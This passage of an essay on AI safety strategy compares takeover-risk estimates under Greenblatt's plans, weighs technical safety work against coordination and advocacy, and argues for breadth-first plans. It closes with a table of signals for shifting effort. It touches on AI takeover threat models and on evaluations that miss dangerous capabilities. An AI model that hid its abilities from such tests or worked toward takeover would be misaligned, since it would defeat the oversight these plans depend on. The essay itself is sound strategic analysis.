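An unlikely plan can still deserve effort if it would reduce the risk enough. In 2025, Greenblatt tentatively estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. A campaign that moved one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would reduce the overall risk by 0.38 points, since the two plans differ by 38 points. If Plan D has a 40% chance of happening, a research project that cut the risk under it from 45% to 44% would reduce the overall risk by 0.40 points, almost the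 same amount.

Greenblatt has since raised his estimate of the risk under Plan A to about 19%, which lowers the campaign's benefit to 0.26 points. The comparison therefore depends on guesses, and on whether one point of political change is easier to achieve than one point of safety. Still, his figures suggest that modest progress is worth pursuing. Moving from Plan E to Plan D removes 30 points of risk, nearly as much as moving from D to A did on his original numbers, and it may require only persuading one company to support a small safety team.

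### Where the next person should go

The next person to enter either field should work where they would reduce risk most. This depends on how much each field matters, how much difference extra work would make, how many people already work in it, and what the person is good at.

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the best recent count, estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. His 2022 figures were 300 and 100, so the two fields have since become close in size.

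Each field has gaps that don't appear in the totals. Jason Green-Lowe, who led an American advocacy group, estimated in 2025 that AI governance in the United States had about 203 full-time researchers and 56 advocates. He had an interest in showing that advocates were scarce, and such counts leave out most civil servants and diplomats who deal with AI. Still, 3.6 researchers per advocate seems high for a field whose proposals have no effect until politicians adopt them.

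Suppose, as a simplification, that each doubling of a field's workforce brings the same benefit. The value of one more person is then proportional to the field's importance divided by its headcount. If technical and non-technical work were equally important, the next person would add 20% more in non-technical work (600 ÷ 500). But if technical work were even a quarter more important, the next person would add more there, so the totals are little help in choosing between the two. The gap between advocacy and governance research is larger. If they were equally important, the next advocate would be worth 3.6 times as much as the next researcher, and research would have to be more than 3.6 times as important as advocacy to reverse that conclusion.

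Skill can outweigh the case for joining the field with fewer people. Someone five times better at research than at persuading ministers should probably stay in research. A field may also have few people for a good reason. Clumsy advocates could turn AI safety into a partisan cause, and if coordination can achieve only a little, extra people would be wasted however few already work on it.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo suggests different work for people with different skills. He wants people who understand hardware to build verification devices and auditing tools that protect trade secrets. For policy specialists, he suggests chip tracking, whistleblower protection, and limits on how companies use their computing power, such as a rule that 80% of it must go to serving customers. The engineers would be doing technical work to support coordination, and McAleese's two totals don't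 show how many such people there are.

Ord's argument for growth also applies here. Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker, argues that many people about to join established research groups would achieve more by helping to train others or bring them into the field. That seems right for some of them, but the recruiting example shows the danger of giving everyone the same advice.

### Plans that survive a failure

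*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* criticises plans in which every step depends on the one before. It lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan relies on, including that capabilities improve without sudden jumps, that tests reveal dangerous abilities, and that an AI clever enough to solve alignment isn't itself a mortal threat. According to the essay, the whole plan fails if any of the eight is false. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the plan would have only a 43% chance of working (0.9⁸).

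A breadth-first plan includes several actions that rely on different conditions, so that one can work when others fail. If three independent actions each had a 50% chance of working, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one worked. The advantage shrinks if the same mistake could defeat all three. For example, two safety methods that rely on the same test for dangerous abilities would probably fail together.

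A good argument for working on coordination and technical safety at once is that they tend to fail for different reasons, so one may succeed when the other doesn't. An alignment method may work, for example, even if a president refuses to sign a treaty. But the benefit can disappear if they compete for the same people. Suppose technical work would have a 40% chance of preventing disaster if it got all the available people, and a treaty campaign would have a 20% chance if it got them instead. If the campaign could draw on people who would never have done technical work, doing both would have a 52% chance of success. If dividing the same people cut the chances to 30% and 15%, the combined chance would be about 40%, about the same as technical work alone. Doing both therefore helps most when the two efforts need different skills, as they often do.

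Plan A looks fragile by this standard. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Marius Hobbhahn says he first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right, though he came to see this as a sign of how hard the problem is. Greenblatt replies that Plan A is reasonably robust, since verification and openness about research would achieve a lot even if governments carried out the rest badly. Nate Soares doubts that it would work as written, but thinks it could produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop completely. Both replies are reasons to start with the parts that several plans share. Verification is the clearest example, because it would help with a cap, a halt or a looser agreement, although it would do little for a company acting alone.

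### What should change the balance

The right division of effort will change as evidence comes in. These observations would each be a reason to move some people or money.

| Observation | Move effort towards | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Washington or Beijing formally proposes a verified limit on training | Coordination, especially verification | Negotiators will need methods and staff quickly |
| Tests keep missing serious failures that appear later in use | Coordination | Safety probably needs more time than one company's lead can provide |
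| Companies leave effective safety methods unused because of their cost | Coordination | Better methods won't help much until every developer has to use them |
| The US–China incident channel still has no definition of an incident by the end of 2027 | Technical work that companies would adopt unprompted | Even an easy agreement has proved too hard |
| A cheap method also prevents failures that its designers never tested for | Technical work | Developers may adopt it without a treaty |
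| AI does most of the research at a leading company, and no limit is in sight | Technical work that a small team could use within months | A treaty's long chain of steps would probably finish too late |
| Outside experts repeatedly defeat the equipment for verifying limits | Technical work on verification | Governments won't rely on a limit they can't check |
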